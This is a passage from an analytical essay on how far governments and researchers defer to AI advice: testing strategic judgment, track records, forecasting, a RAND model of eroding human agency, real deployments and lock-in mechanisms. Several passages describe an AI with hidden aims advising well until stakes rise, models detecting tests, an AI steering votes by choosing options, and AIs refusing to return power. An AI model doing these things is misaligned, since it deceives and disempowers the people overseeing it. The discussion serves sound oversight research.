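The removal is necessary because a model can pass a test of judgment by remembering the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model five episodes, three from the history of science and two invented, and asked which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87 percent of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48 percent of the time when every name was disguised, which is no better than guessing. Five episodes is a very small sample, but the same thing could easily happen with strategy. A model might recommend a naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis only because it has read that President Kennedy chose one and war did not follow.

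Asking a current model to behave as if its training had ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on old text, but later knowledge can still get in. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), Talkie, a model trained on text from before about 1930, named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and cited three of his New Deal laws. Researchers can look for such leaks by measuring how much probability a model assigns to later events, but *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) concludes that this measure cannot rule them out. AI safety results from 2024 would probably be harder to remove than the New Deal, since many later papers, forum posts and pieces of code repeat them.

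When such a model fails, it is hard to know why. *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a *Nature* feature, describes a model that the AI researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Given observations that had led physicists to quantum mechanics and relativity, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed. A model trained on so little text may be weaker than current systems in every respect, so its failure is poor evidence about their judgment.

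Redwood Research suggests avoiding the leaks by using unpublished research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two groups that study risks from advanced AI, both have unpublished work that may resemble the hardest kinds of research to check. Developers could see whether an AI system reproduces or improves on it. But the amount of this work is limited, and a system that disagreed with it might be right.

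The paper also proposes studying how behavior changes as supervision gets worse. For example, a developer could train one model with reviewers who spend ten minutes on each answer and another with reviewers who spend a day, then have a more careful team grade both models. Similar grades would give the developer some reason to expect good work on tasks that nobody can review properly, while much worse work from the model with less review would be a warning. The developer could repeat this with longer tasks and stronger models, and extrapolate the trend to work it cannot check.

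A large trial project could supplement these experiments. Redwood Research calculates that a trial one-fifth as long as the planned period of deference could equal several years of work by many people, if the AIs work 50 times as fast as humans. People would still have to judge the result. Models also often detect that they are being tested, which weakens any evidence from their behavior.

Redwood Research thinks an AI's ability to make good strategic decisions is harder to test on historical examples than its ability to do research. It suggests that if strategy were the only thing developers could not test, people could keep making those decisions for a while and accept the loss of speed.

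### How long a track record has to be

The head of government in the treaty case relied partly on the system's excellent record on smaller questions. A record on large questions would be better evidence, but it would take a long time to build.

Suppose an ordinary adviser is right 60 percent of the time and the government wants to know whether the AI system is right 70 percent of the time. It allows a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a 60 percent adviser is better than that, and it wants an 80 percent chance of recognizing a 70 percent adviser. The number of decisions with known outcomes that it needs is about

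*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 142.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the two chosen error rates, and the square roots measure how much luck affects each adviser's results. The formula divides by the difference in the advisers' accuracy and then squares the result, so detecting a small difference takes many more decisions. Telling 65 percent from 60 percent would take about 580. The calculation treats the ordinary adviser's 60 percent as known. If the government had to estimate both advisers' accuracy from separate sets of decisions, it would need about 280 for each in the original comparison.

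Suppose a leader makes one major strategic decision a month over a four-year term, and half of them have clear results before the term ends. That gives 24 usable decisions, and collecting 140 at this rate would take more than 23 years. With only 24, the same test would identify the better adviser less than a quarter of the time. Even these 24 would have to be reasonably similar, since a record of good advice on taxes is weak evidence that advice on treaties will be good. The developer would also probably have replaced the model several times during the term, so much of the record would come from earlier models.

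A much better adviser would stand out sooner, after about 14 decisions if it were right 90 percent of the time. However, no record of this kind rules out scheming, because an AI with hidden aims would have good reason to advise well until a decision mattered enough to those aims.

### What forecasting tournaments measure

Forecasting is the best-measured skill that resembles strategy, because tournaments can score hundreds of questions in a few months. Typical questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus in spring 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date.

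AI systems now do about as well as skilled people on such questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 points in the spring and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The summer lead could easily be luck, though four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. AI systems also took the top two places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines, and AFP reported that no AI had won it before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found much the same when it compared AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark.

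These results apply to the best systems, and a minister may not be using one. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round trailed the professionals by about 12 points. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots, which combined a standard Claude model with a news service, came 33rd when ranked against the 54 most active participants in the spring cup.

Forecasters also often have a market price to guide them, which strategists lack for questions such as whether a secret treaty will last twenty years. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they could see, so they would have done better to copy it. None demonstrably beat it.

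Skill at short-term forecasting may also weaken as forecasts reach further ahead. *Introducing talkie* measured how surprising descriptions of later events were to a model trained on text from before 1931. Surprise rose for events after that date, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. The measure is crude, because later descriptions may also contain unfamiliar words, but the result fits the ordinary expectation that distant events are harder to foresee.

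The larger difference is that a forecaster answers a question somebody else has written, while a strategist has to decide what to do. The head of government needs to know what would happen under each treaty, but only the forecast for the treaty the government signs will ever have a result. The best option might be a third treaty that nobody has drafted. Tesla does not change its deliveries to prove a forecaster wrong, but the rival may change its behavior once it sees what the government has signed, or even ask an AI system how to exploit the terms.

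Forecasting results are still relevant, because the advice in the treaty case rests on a forecast. A system that did badly on short questions about the rival government should not guide such a decision. Doing well on them is weaker evidence, because many systems could do so and still give poor advice about the treaties.

Redwood Research proposes a way to make forecasting a harder test. Developers would avoid training a system directly on forecasts, then give it enormous resources and ask for the most accurate forecasts it can produce. To do well, the system would have to decide how to divide its effort, weigh conflicting evidence and perhaps train a copy of itself for the task. The forecasts would be easy to score, but producing them would require some of the planning and judgment that strategy requires.

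### Why people can trust doctors and economists

People already defer to doctors and economists whose reasoning they cannot check, so it might seem unfair to demand more of an AI system, especially one with a better record than many human experts.

A patient who cannot assess a diagnosis relies on other people who can. Examiners test doctors before they may practice, colleagues trained elsewhere give second opinions, and hospitals review unexpected deaths. A doctor who makes serious mistakes can lose a lawsuit or a license. For many treatments, researchers have also run randomized trials, which give a good estimate of what would have happened without the treatment. Before such trials existed, physicians bled their patients for centuries, and patients trusted them.

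Economists are a closer comparison, because recessions are rare, governments cannot run most policies as experiments, and people disagree about how much unemployment is worth accepting for lower inflation. Economists' advice is often wrong. Central banks deal with this partly by having committees vote and by publishing forecasts, which economists in universities, banks and opposition parties then criticize. These practices make mistakes easier to notice, though they do not prove that a decision on interest rates is right. The committee can usually reverse a mistake at a later meeting.

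AI advisers on strategy get much less independent checking. Their developers carry out much of the testing, and outside evaluators depend on developers for access, as METR did when Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. A second opinion may come from a system trained on the same text. One model can also advise many governments at once, so its mistakes would affect more than one of them. In the treaty case, both countries might consult the same model about each other.

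Governments could record each AI recommendation and the forecasts behind it before anyone knows the outcome, then publish the results later. They could also buy advice from competing developers and pay a separate team to find faults in it. For routine policy, this might produce a useful record within a few years. It would help less with rare decisions such as treaties, because the record would grow too slowly.

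A harder version of the objection is that a national security adviser has no long record of resolved decisions either, yet presidents have gone to war on such people's advice. That is a fair criticism of governments, and an AI system might well give better advice. But leaders usually hear from several human advisers who disagree, and people have long experience of how ambition, loyalty and flattery distort advice. As Redwood Research points out, people are much less familiar with how AI systems' abilities and habits vary. When neither kind of adviser can show that it is reliable, a leader has good reason to prefer the option that a later government could undo, which in the treaty case is the slowdown treaty.

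## Measuring how far leaders and researchers already defer

The number of officials who use AI is a poor measure of deference. A ministry where everyone uses a chatbot to find documents may defer less than one where a single minister accepts its judgment on a treaty. A better measure would track who has the power to settle a decision. In April 2026, RAND, an American policy research institute, published a model of this kind in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026). The paper traces how power shifts as AI systems take part in decisions, and looks for the point at which the shift could become irreversible.

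### Counting who can settle a decision

The model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if, whenever its members agree, the group adopts their choice regardless of how everyone else votes. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four members are also decisive, but not minimal, because they would still have a majority after losing one.

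Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or how widely the power to settle decisions is spread;
- the size of the minimal coalitions, or how few members can settle a decision;
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, or how many of their members are human.

They also describe three ways AI erodes human agency. Organizations can remove people from decisions, give AI systems a say in them, or let AI systems choose which options people see.

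The five-seat committee shows how the metrics change when some members are AIs. It has ten minimal coalitions, because there are ten ways to choose three members out of five. If *h* members are human, the number of all-human minimal coalitions is *h*(*h* − 1)(*h* − 2)/6.

| Seats held by AIs | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AIs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
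| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AIs on the committee, the three humans can still pass a measure on their own, but only if they all agree. With three AIs, the two humans need an AI's vote to pass anything, while the AIs can pass anything they agree on. Minimal coalitions have three members in both cases, so tracking only their size would miss the change.

Removing people has a different effect. If two of five human members leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three form a majority. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and their size falls from three to two. The composition metric would not show this change because every member is still human.

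The count can understate the influence of AIs with similar judgment. If two of the five members are copies of one model and always vote together, they win whenever at least one of the three humans votes with them. If the humans voted independently and were each equally likely to vote either way, the copies would win seven votes in eight.

Counting all-human coalitions can also exaggerate the AI's influence. A single AI member cuts the number of these coalitions from ten to four, but its vote matters only when the four humans split evenly, which would seldom happen on a committee whose members usually agree.

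A more basic difficulty is that an observer cannot tell from a committee's membership whose judgment each member follows. If three of five human ministers always vote as an AI system recommends, the committee formally has ten all-human coalitions but in practice has none, because the two independent ministers cannot win without the others. To apply the model to deference, an observer has to find out how members decide their votes as well as who they are.

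The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition would win even if everyone else voted against it, and nothing could pass without all of its members. Moon and Boudreaux offer this end state as a fixed point for measuring how far power has already shifted. But the comparison measures how concentrated power is, and the coalition need not include any AI. A dictator fits the definition, as do three generals who must all agree. An organization could also become unable to reverse the shift well before it reached this state, if the people who used to make its decisions had left.

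### An AI that only drafts the options

The count fails most clearly when AI systems choose the options. Suppose five human ministers decide by majority between the slowdown treaty, the enforcement treaty and no treaty at all. An AI system reviews the drafts and puts two options to a vote. The ministers have these preferences:

| Ministers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
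| Two | Slowdown treaty | Enforcement treaty | No treaty |
| Two | Enforcement treaty | No treaty | Slowdown treaty |
| One | No treaty | Slowdown treaty | Enforcement treaty |

If the system offers a choice between the two treaties, the slowdown treaty wins by three votes to two. If it offers a choice between the enforcement treaty and no treaty, the enforcement treaty wins by four to one. If it offers a choice between the slowdown treaty and no treaty, the ministers vote three to two to sign nothing. The system therefore determines the result by choosing the pair, even though it has no vote, every minister votes freely, and the committee's ten minimal winning coalitions still consist only of ministers.

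Social choice theorists have known about such cycles since the eighteenth century, and a human chair can exploit them too. Whoever exploits them can get any option chosen only if the ministers' preferences are arranged in a particular way. But in the simpler case where one option would beat all the others, a system that drafts the shortlist can influence the outcome by leaving that option off.

Leaders may not notice when an AI narrows their options. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three routes, because people don't know about the options that an AI has excluded. A cabinet could check for this by having a few officials draw up a shortlist before they see the system's, then comparing the two. Boudreaux does something similar when he uses AI. He lays out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that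 he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

### Practical signs of deference

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and whether the system handles one task or many. These are easier to record than coalitions, and how they change over time matters more than any single measurement.

People may rarely override advice because it is good or because they have stopped checking it. If officials override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, they may have caught every mistake if only 20 were wrong, but at most a fifth of them if 100 were. A department can estimate how many mistakes get through by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong in with the real ones. If officials approve 40 out of 50 of these, their review is catching few mistakes. This method works only where somebody knows the right answer, so it would suit decisions on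 benefit claims better than decisions on treaties.

People can check less when they have less time to decide. Eight minutes might be enough to catch a wrong date in a permit application, but probably not to question a forecast about a foreign government. Shorter deadlines can be harmless if the questions have become simpler, so an auditor would need to compare decisions of similar difficulty.

The range of tasks officials give an AI system also matters. If the same system recommends a tax, writes the economic forecast and monitors the results, officials are close to an epistemic handoff, because nearly all their facts come from it.

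Another sign of deference is whether reviewers reconstruct the reasoning behind a recommendation or merely approve it. Reviewers who reconstruct it can usually name a fact that would have changed their minds. Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the system's. If these first answers often differ from the recommendation but the final decisions almost never do, the system is changing what reviewers decide. It may have persuaded them with evidence they can assess, which would not be deference, so the auditor also has to ask why they changed their answers.

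### What governments have announced and what they use

Public announcements rarely contain any of these figures. They show that a system exists, and sometimes that officials have used it, but much more evidence is needed to show that its advice changed a decision. The table gives the status of some prominent cases.

| Case | Status | Evidence of a changed decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser to the United Arab Emirates' cabinet | Approved for use in September 2026 | Reports name no such decision |
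| AI platform in Abu Dhabi's Executive Council | In use at a meeting in September 2026 | Press coverage credits it with shaping discussion |
| Albania's AI minister choosing tender winners | Promised | None |
| AI assistants for Albanian members of parliament | Promised for the end of 2026 | None |
| Swedish prime minister's use of chatbots | In use in 2025, by his own account | He described it as a second opinion |
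| AI recommendations for US strikes on Iran | Reported as in use in early 2026 | One trade article says strikes followed them |

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving AI a formal place in cabinet work. Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, reports that on September 2 the cabinet approved a system of 32 specialized AI assistants. They will analyze policies, laws and strategies, assess their likely effects, look at what other countries do, make recommendations, and work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, wants "faster and more accurate decisions".

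This plan deserves attention by Boudreaux's signs because it covers a wide range of tasks and is meant to speed up decisions. The same system would also recommend policies and help monitor them, so ministers might learn of a bad recommendation only through the system that made it. This doesn't show that ministers defer to the system. They may read its analysis, argue about it and reject much of it, and the announcement gives no figures for how often they reject its recommendations.

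Two weeks later, the council that governs the emirate of Abu Dhabi used AI tools in a meeting. According to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting to use agentic AI platform* (2026), the tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes". At the meeting, the crown prince approved a nurseries project and the expansion of a strategy for making the emirate more livable. If the tools affected which programs the council discussed, this would be a small case of AI choosing the options, but the council might have approved the same projects anyway. In November, the federal cabinet unveiled FedAI, a platform for using AI across government services, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

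Albania's AI minister, Diella, apparently has less influence than its title suggests. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services, and that September Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". In *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, Shehu (2026) found in February that Diella was still technically a chatbot, and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it makes decisions on its own. By August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

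On November 17, 2026, Rama announced a second avatar, Gjoni, that would soon handle a series of procurement processes. In Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* ("After Diella Comes Gjoni"), he says the two will eventually be much more in control of the process, and that losing bidders will be able to check the records of the process page by page. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into public procurement.

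If bidders really can inspect the records, they might be able to check an AI's choice of winner fairly well. A company that lost a road contract knows what it bid and has a strong reason to look for mistakes. But ministers who accepted the system's choices would also be relying on the people who run it and set its criteria. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging other tenders, although the accusations do not cover Diella's own development.

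Rama's government has also promised AI assistants to legislators. *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, an article by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, says the government expects to have 83 of them working by the end of 2026, each serving one member of parliament. Most of their output, such as session transcripts and summaries of what a member missed, can be checked against a recording. But they are also supposed to suggest strategic responses during debates, when a member has perhaps a minute to evaluate each one.

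These cases show why counting the seats AI holds can be a misleading measure of deference. Albania's cabinet nominally includes an AI, Diella, while the UAE's system is only an adviser, but the UAE's ministers could easily be relying on AI more.

Some heads of government use ordinary chatbots without any formal arrangement. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat quite often, if only for a second opinion. He said he asked what others had done and whether the government should think the opposite. Such questions can widen a leader's options rather than let an AI narrow them. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. It is unclear from his account whether an answer ever changed a policy, and a leader might not know, since people can later mistake a chatbot's idea for their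 own.

### Armed forces and company boards

Military planners work under greater time pressure. Barnes writes in *Computational Vassalage* that US forces struck thousands of targets in Iran in early 2026 based on recommendations from the Maven Smart System, a military data platform that incorporated Anthropic's model Claude. The article appeared in a trade publication and is weak evidence for such a large claim. Barnes also doesn't report how many recommendations officers rejected or how they checked the rest.

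The time available would matter a great deal here. If ten officers reviewed 1,000 proposed targets in 24 hours without a break, each target would get about 14 minutes of one officer's time. In that time, an officer might confirm that a building is where the system places it, but would struggle to judge independently what goes on inside. An officer who accepts a target list without checking it defers on matters of life and death, but not necessarily on strategy, since a human government may still have decided by its own judgment whether to go to war.

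In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he was using a chatbot to help improve his decisions as a commander. His remark, like Kristersson's, shows that he used one but gives little indication of how far he deferred to it.

In 2024 International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting board observer. In 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced a voting AI board member. RAND's composition metric would count only the Kazakh case. But an observer that analyzes the company's data before every meeting may well affect more decisions than a single vote, which changes the outcome only when the other directors are evenly split.

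### What researchers delegate

AI companies keep better records of how their staff use AI. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. On average, they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work. More than half thought they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. They tended to delegate tasks that were easy to verify, dull or low-stakes, and to keep high-level planning and design choices that required taste or knowledge of the organization.

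In these answers, people delegate execution but still choose the direction. But Anthropic's usage data show the boundary between the two moving. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that its coding agent took without human input roughly doubled, from about 10 to 21, and the number of human messages per session fell by a third. Longer runs leave more small choices to the agent, such as how to structure a program or which error to pursue first.

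The survey is more than a year old, and the company's research has sped up considerably since then. It also relied on employees' self-reports. Researchers who choose their own projects may still have taken the idea from a list that Claude generated, or dropped a different project because Claude rated it unpromising. A laboratory could check this by recording who first proposed each large experiment, which alternatives the staff considered, and how often they went against the model's ranking. This record would be much more informative about strategy than the share of code that AI writes.

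### Experiments on following AI advice

Experiments can separate the effect of advice from everything else that influences a decision. An experimenter gives similar people the same problem, randomly varies what the AI recommends, and compares their choices. In the treaty case, the effect of the advice would be

P(sign the enforcement treaty | AI recommends it) − P(sign it | AI recommends the slowdown treaty).

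If 80 percent of officials signed in the first group and 30 percent in the second, the advice would have raised the signing rate by 50 percentage points. With 100 officials in each group, the margin of error would be about 12 points. A government could run this as an exercise with invented countries, though officials may take more care when the treaty is real.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues measured how often people deferred to a robot in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw images briefly, judged whether each target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard the robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgment 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50, which is no better than guessing. The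 participants were students and online volunteers, so trained officers might resist better. Participants also had only their memory of the image to weigh against the robot's opinion. A leader who poorly understands a rival's intentions may be in a similar position.

People also follow wrong AI advice on business strategy when they have the information to catch the error. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). One task asked which of a company's brands its chief executive should invest in. The experimenters designed it so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong but a careful reader of the interview notes could get it right. About 84 percent of the consultants working without AI answered correctly, compared with 70 percent of those who used GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who were also trained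 to use it. The training apparently failed to teach them when to distrust the model. Current models would probably solve this problem, but the result suggests that professionals may miss an AI's error even when they have the evidence against it.

Advice can also shift managers' forecasts. In an experiment that José Parra-Moyano and colleagues described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives predicted the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT. On average, those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5, and those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2. The ChatGPT group's revised forecasts were less accurate. This is weak evidence about who forecasts better, because the experiment covered one share price over one month and a rise in the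 price would have reversed the ranking. It is stronger evidence that consulting a chatbot and talking to colleagues shift forecasts in different directions.

Officials do not always give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, which may have made them warier than usual. The finding is also only a comparison, and people can defer heavily to both algorithms and human experts.

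How far people defer to AI seems to depend on their experience with it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its help. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of governments, a ministry might become most deferential soon after its first successes with AI.

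These experiments weaken the assumption that human approval protects against bad advice. They are not a basis for estimating how often actual cabinets defer, because cabinets have more time, more advisers and more at stake. Like the debate experiments, they use only questions with known answers.

### Whether a gradual change can have a threshold

All these measures come in degrees, which supports an objection to the idea of a lock-in threshold. Clymer expects human influence over AI development to decline continuously, and the reader who found Kokotajlo's terms too vague doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing off trust. If reliance grows by many small steps, any date a historian picks as the point of no return will be arbitrary. Each step may also be sensible. Boudreaux agrees that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their agency, and thinks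 the loss might even feel like a relief.

Yet he also expects a threshold. The two views are compatible, because a slow change can end in what Capoccia and Kelemen call a tipping point. MIT describes a model in which AI that gives people very accurate information discourages them from learning for themselves, which slowly erodes the general knowledge that everyone shares. Each person learns only a little less, but shared knowledge needs constant upkeep, and the model has a critical level that acts as a tipping point. Whether real institutions behave like this depends on how their skills decay and recover.

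Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, try to define the crossing point. They measure the control that a person, office or AI system has as

control = rate × impact × reach × share.

Rate is how many decisions an AI system or human office makes in a given time, impact is how much each decision matters, and reach is how many places each one affects. Share is the fraction of decisions that take effect and that no one outside can reverse in substance. Control passes to an AI system when its total is higher than every human office's and it has some authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources or its own expansion.

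Suppose that each week the most powerful office in a ministry makes 20 decisions, all of which take effect, and an AI system makes 400 recommendations of the same impact and reach. If 4 percent of the recommendations take effect without real review, the system's control is 16 and the office's is 20. At 6 percent, the system's control is 24, more than the office's. Probably nobody in the ministry would notice the difference between 4 and 6 percent.

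This definition draws a sharp line but is somewhat unrealistic. It compares the AI system with each human office separately, so a system with a score of 24 would outrank ten offices with 20 each, even though the offices together had more than eight times as much control. Impact is also very hard to quantify. Most importantly, the minister may still be able to switch the system off, in which case the ministry has not crossed a lock-in threshold.

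The objection is right that people may be unable to name the day they cross the threshold, and no single measure of reliance will identify it. Some points along the way can still be harder to reverse than others. Once a third AI joins the five-seat committee, the humans can no longer win a vote by themselves. This is still reversible if a parliament can dismiss the AI members, but if only the committee can change its own membership, the humans now need an AI's consent to do so. The number of possible three-human majorities falls by six when the first AI joins, by three with the second and by only one with the third. An observer waiting for a large drop would therefore see it two steps before the humans lose their majority, and might mistake the last step for a minor one.

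## How deference could become permanent

On the five-seat committee, the humans needed an AI's consent to dismiss the AI members, because only the committee could change its own membership. Few real institutions work this way. A parliament, for example, can usually vote to stop using an AI adviser. Anyone who thinks deference could become permanent therefore has to explain why the parliament would never hold that vote, or why the vote would not restore the old arrangement. Writers have offered several explanations, but most account only for long-lasting reliance.

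### Dependence on the machine

Weizenbaum made an early version of the argument from dependence in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), and Nicholas Carr quotes the main passage in *Eliza’s world*. Weizenbaum wrote that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so thoroughly integrated into an institution that removing it would fatally damage the institution. He admitted that this is almost a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into a complex human activity may be "an irreversible commitment."

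He also argued that American society could have survived the decades after the Second World War without computers. Government, business and industry adopted them eagerly anyway, and society soon depended on them to survive in the form they had helped create. If he was right, an institution can come to depend on a machine that it did not need at first.

In ben-Aaron's 1985 interview, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, Weizenbaum called the computer a fundamentally conservative force because it had let institutions carry on much as before when they might otherwise have had to change. His example was banking, which he thought computers had revolutionized only superficially. AI advice could have the same effect. An immigration court with a growing backlog might simplify its rules or hire more judges. If an AI system recommends decisions fast enough to clear the backlog, the court can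 keep its old rules and number of judges, but it can no longer manage without the system. Switching the system off would bring back the backlog, probably with more cases than before.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly answered Weizenbaum in *The Machine That Made Us* by replacing the word "computer" in the passage with "printing." The passage still made sense, and Kelly thought it would also hold for writing and the alphabet. Modern societies can't give up any of these technologies, and he thinks societies are better off for having adopted them. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to a technology just because it is indispensable. It is less reassuring about AI advice, because a government can depend on printing and still decide for itself what to print, but it can no longer judge treaties itself once it depends on an AI system to do so.

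In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover agency that they had lost to AI:

- the AI systems would be in control, and would have to decide to give power back;
- people might no longer have the skills to take over;
- removing AI from every decision-making structure that contains it would be costly and complex.

AIs that already held power could refuse to return it, but this explanation assumes the outcome it is meant to explain. The loss of human skills could matter much earlier, though how much depends on how quickly people can relearn them. The prospect of heavy losses makes it unattractive but not impossible to stop deferring to AI, and governments have accepted enormous losses to change course in wartime.

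*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that cost alone could make deference permanent. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they cut it, and each cut leaves them less able to deliberate. Below some threshold of capacity, rebuilding would require years of spending, which always loses out to the latest crisis. People still vote and pass budgets, but the real decisions are made elsewhere. In Sahoo's simulation, capacity falls below this threshold within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions.

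These dates illustrate the argument but are not much use as forecasts, since they come from a simulation of institutions that use AI far more than today's do. Sahoo accepts that an institution could in theory rebuild its expertise, but he claims that no institution responding rationally to its incentives would pay to do so. A parliament can change those incentives, and Sahoo himself proposes budgets for long-term expertise that only a supermajority could alter.

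### Competition with those who keep deferring

Those who stop deferring to AI lose more if their rivals continue to defer. Suppose two hostile governments both let AI systems plan their weapons programs, though each would prefer that people did the planning in both countries. The table shows each government's score, from 0 to 4, for each possible outcome, with the first government's score first.

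| | Second government withdraws | Second government keeps deferring |
|---|---|---|
| **First government withdraws** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First government keeps deferring** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each government scores higher by continuing to defer, whatever the other does. Both therefore score 2, although they would each score 3 if they withdrew together.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* shows how this pressure might play out. By April 2028, the fictional American company OpenBrain has built a superintelligence, Safer-4, with a safety case that AIs mostly wrote. Some people beg for more time to check it, but OpenBrain continues because its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind. A month later, the arms race is leading both countries to trust their AIs more and more.

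Cotton-Barratt and Douglas make a similar argument about companies in *The Choice Transition*. A company can now pursue its owners' and employees' values even when this makes it less efficient, partly because its competitors cannot expand at will and are restrained by their own owners' and employees' consciences. Competitors run by AI might have neither limit, so a company that insisted on slower human judgment could go out of business.

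However, a government that stops deferring falls behind only if the AI's advice was better or faster than what its own people can produce. If the advice was bad, the government gains by stopping. Much of government also doesn't compete with other countries, which gain little when a family court or a pension office slows down.

The participants in a real race can agree to stop. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) argues more generally that ceding decisions to agentic algorithmic systems is not inevitable, because it results from collective human decisions. The slowdown treaty in *AI 2040* would be such an agreement. Rodriguez and Cox say the delay is meant to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the whole transition reversible.

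An agreement has to make cheating unprofitable. In the example, suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a government that secretly keeps deferring before it gains anything, after which both sides go back to deferring. The cheating government's expected score is

4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p*,

which is lower than the 3 it would get from honest withdrawal if *p* is greater than one half.

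Inspectors might reach that level for AI development but would struggle to do so for deference. Most of the verification methods in *AI 2027* concern computing power. Spies can look for large training runs, inspectors can confirm that chips are off, and monitoring hardware can track what the chips are doing. None of this would reveal whether a minister privately asks an AI what to do and then does it. AI-powered lie detection is the only listed method that might, and in the scenario politicians resist it because it would harm their ability to lie. Rival states may therefore find it easier to agree not to build stronger AI than to stop relying on the AI they have.

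### Advice about whether to keep the adviser

A government considering withdrawal will want advice about it, and the best adviser available may be the AI system in question. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, an Oversight Committee of 10 to 20 technology executives and government officials, including the president, controls OpenBrain's AIs. The whole committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AIs' goals and principles. Every member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the AIs, so nobody can secretly get the AIs' help in plotting against the others.

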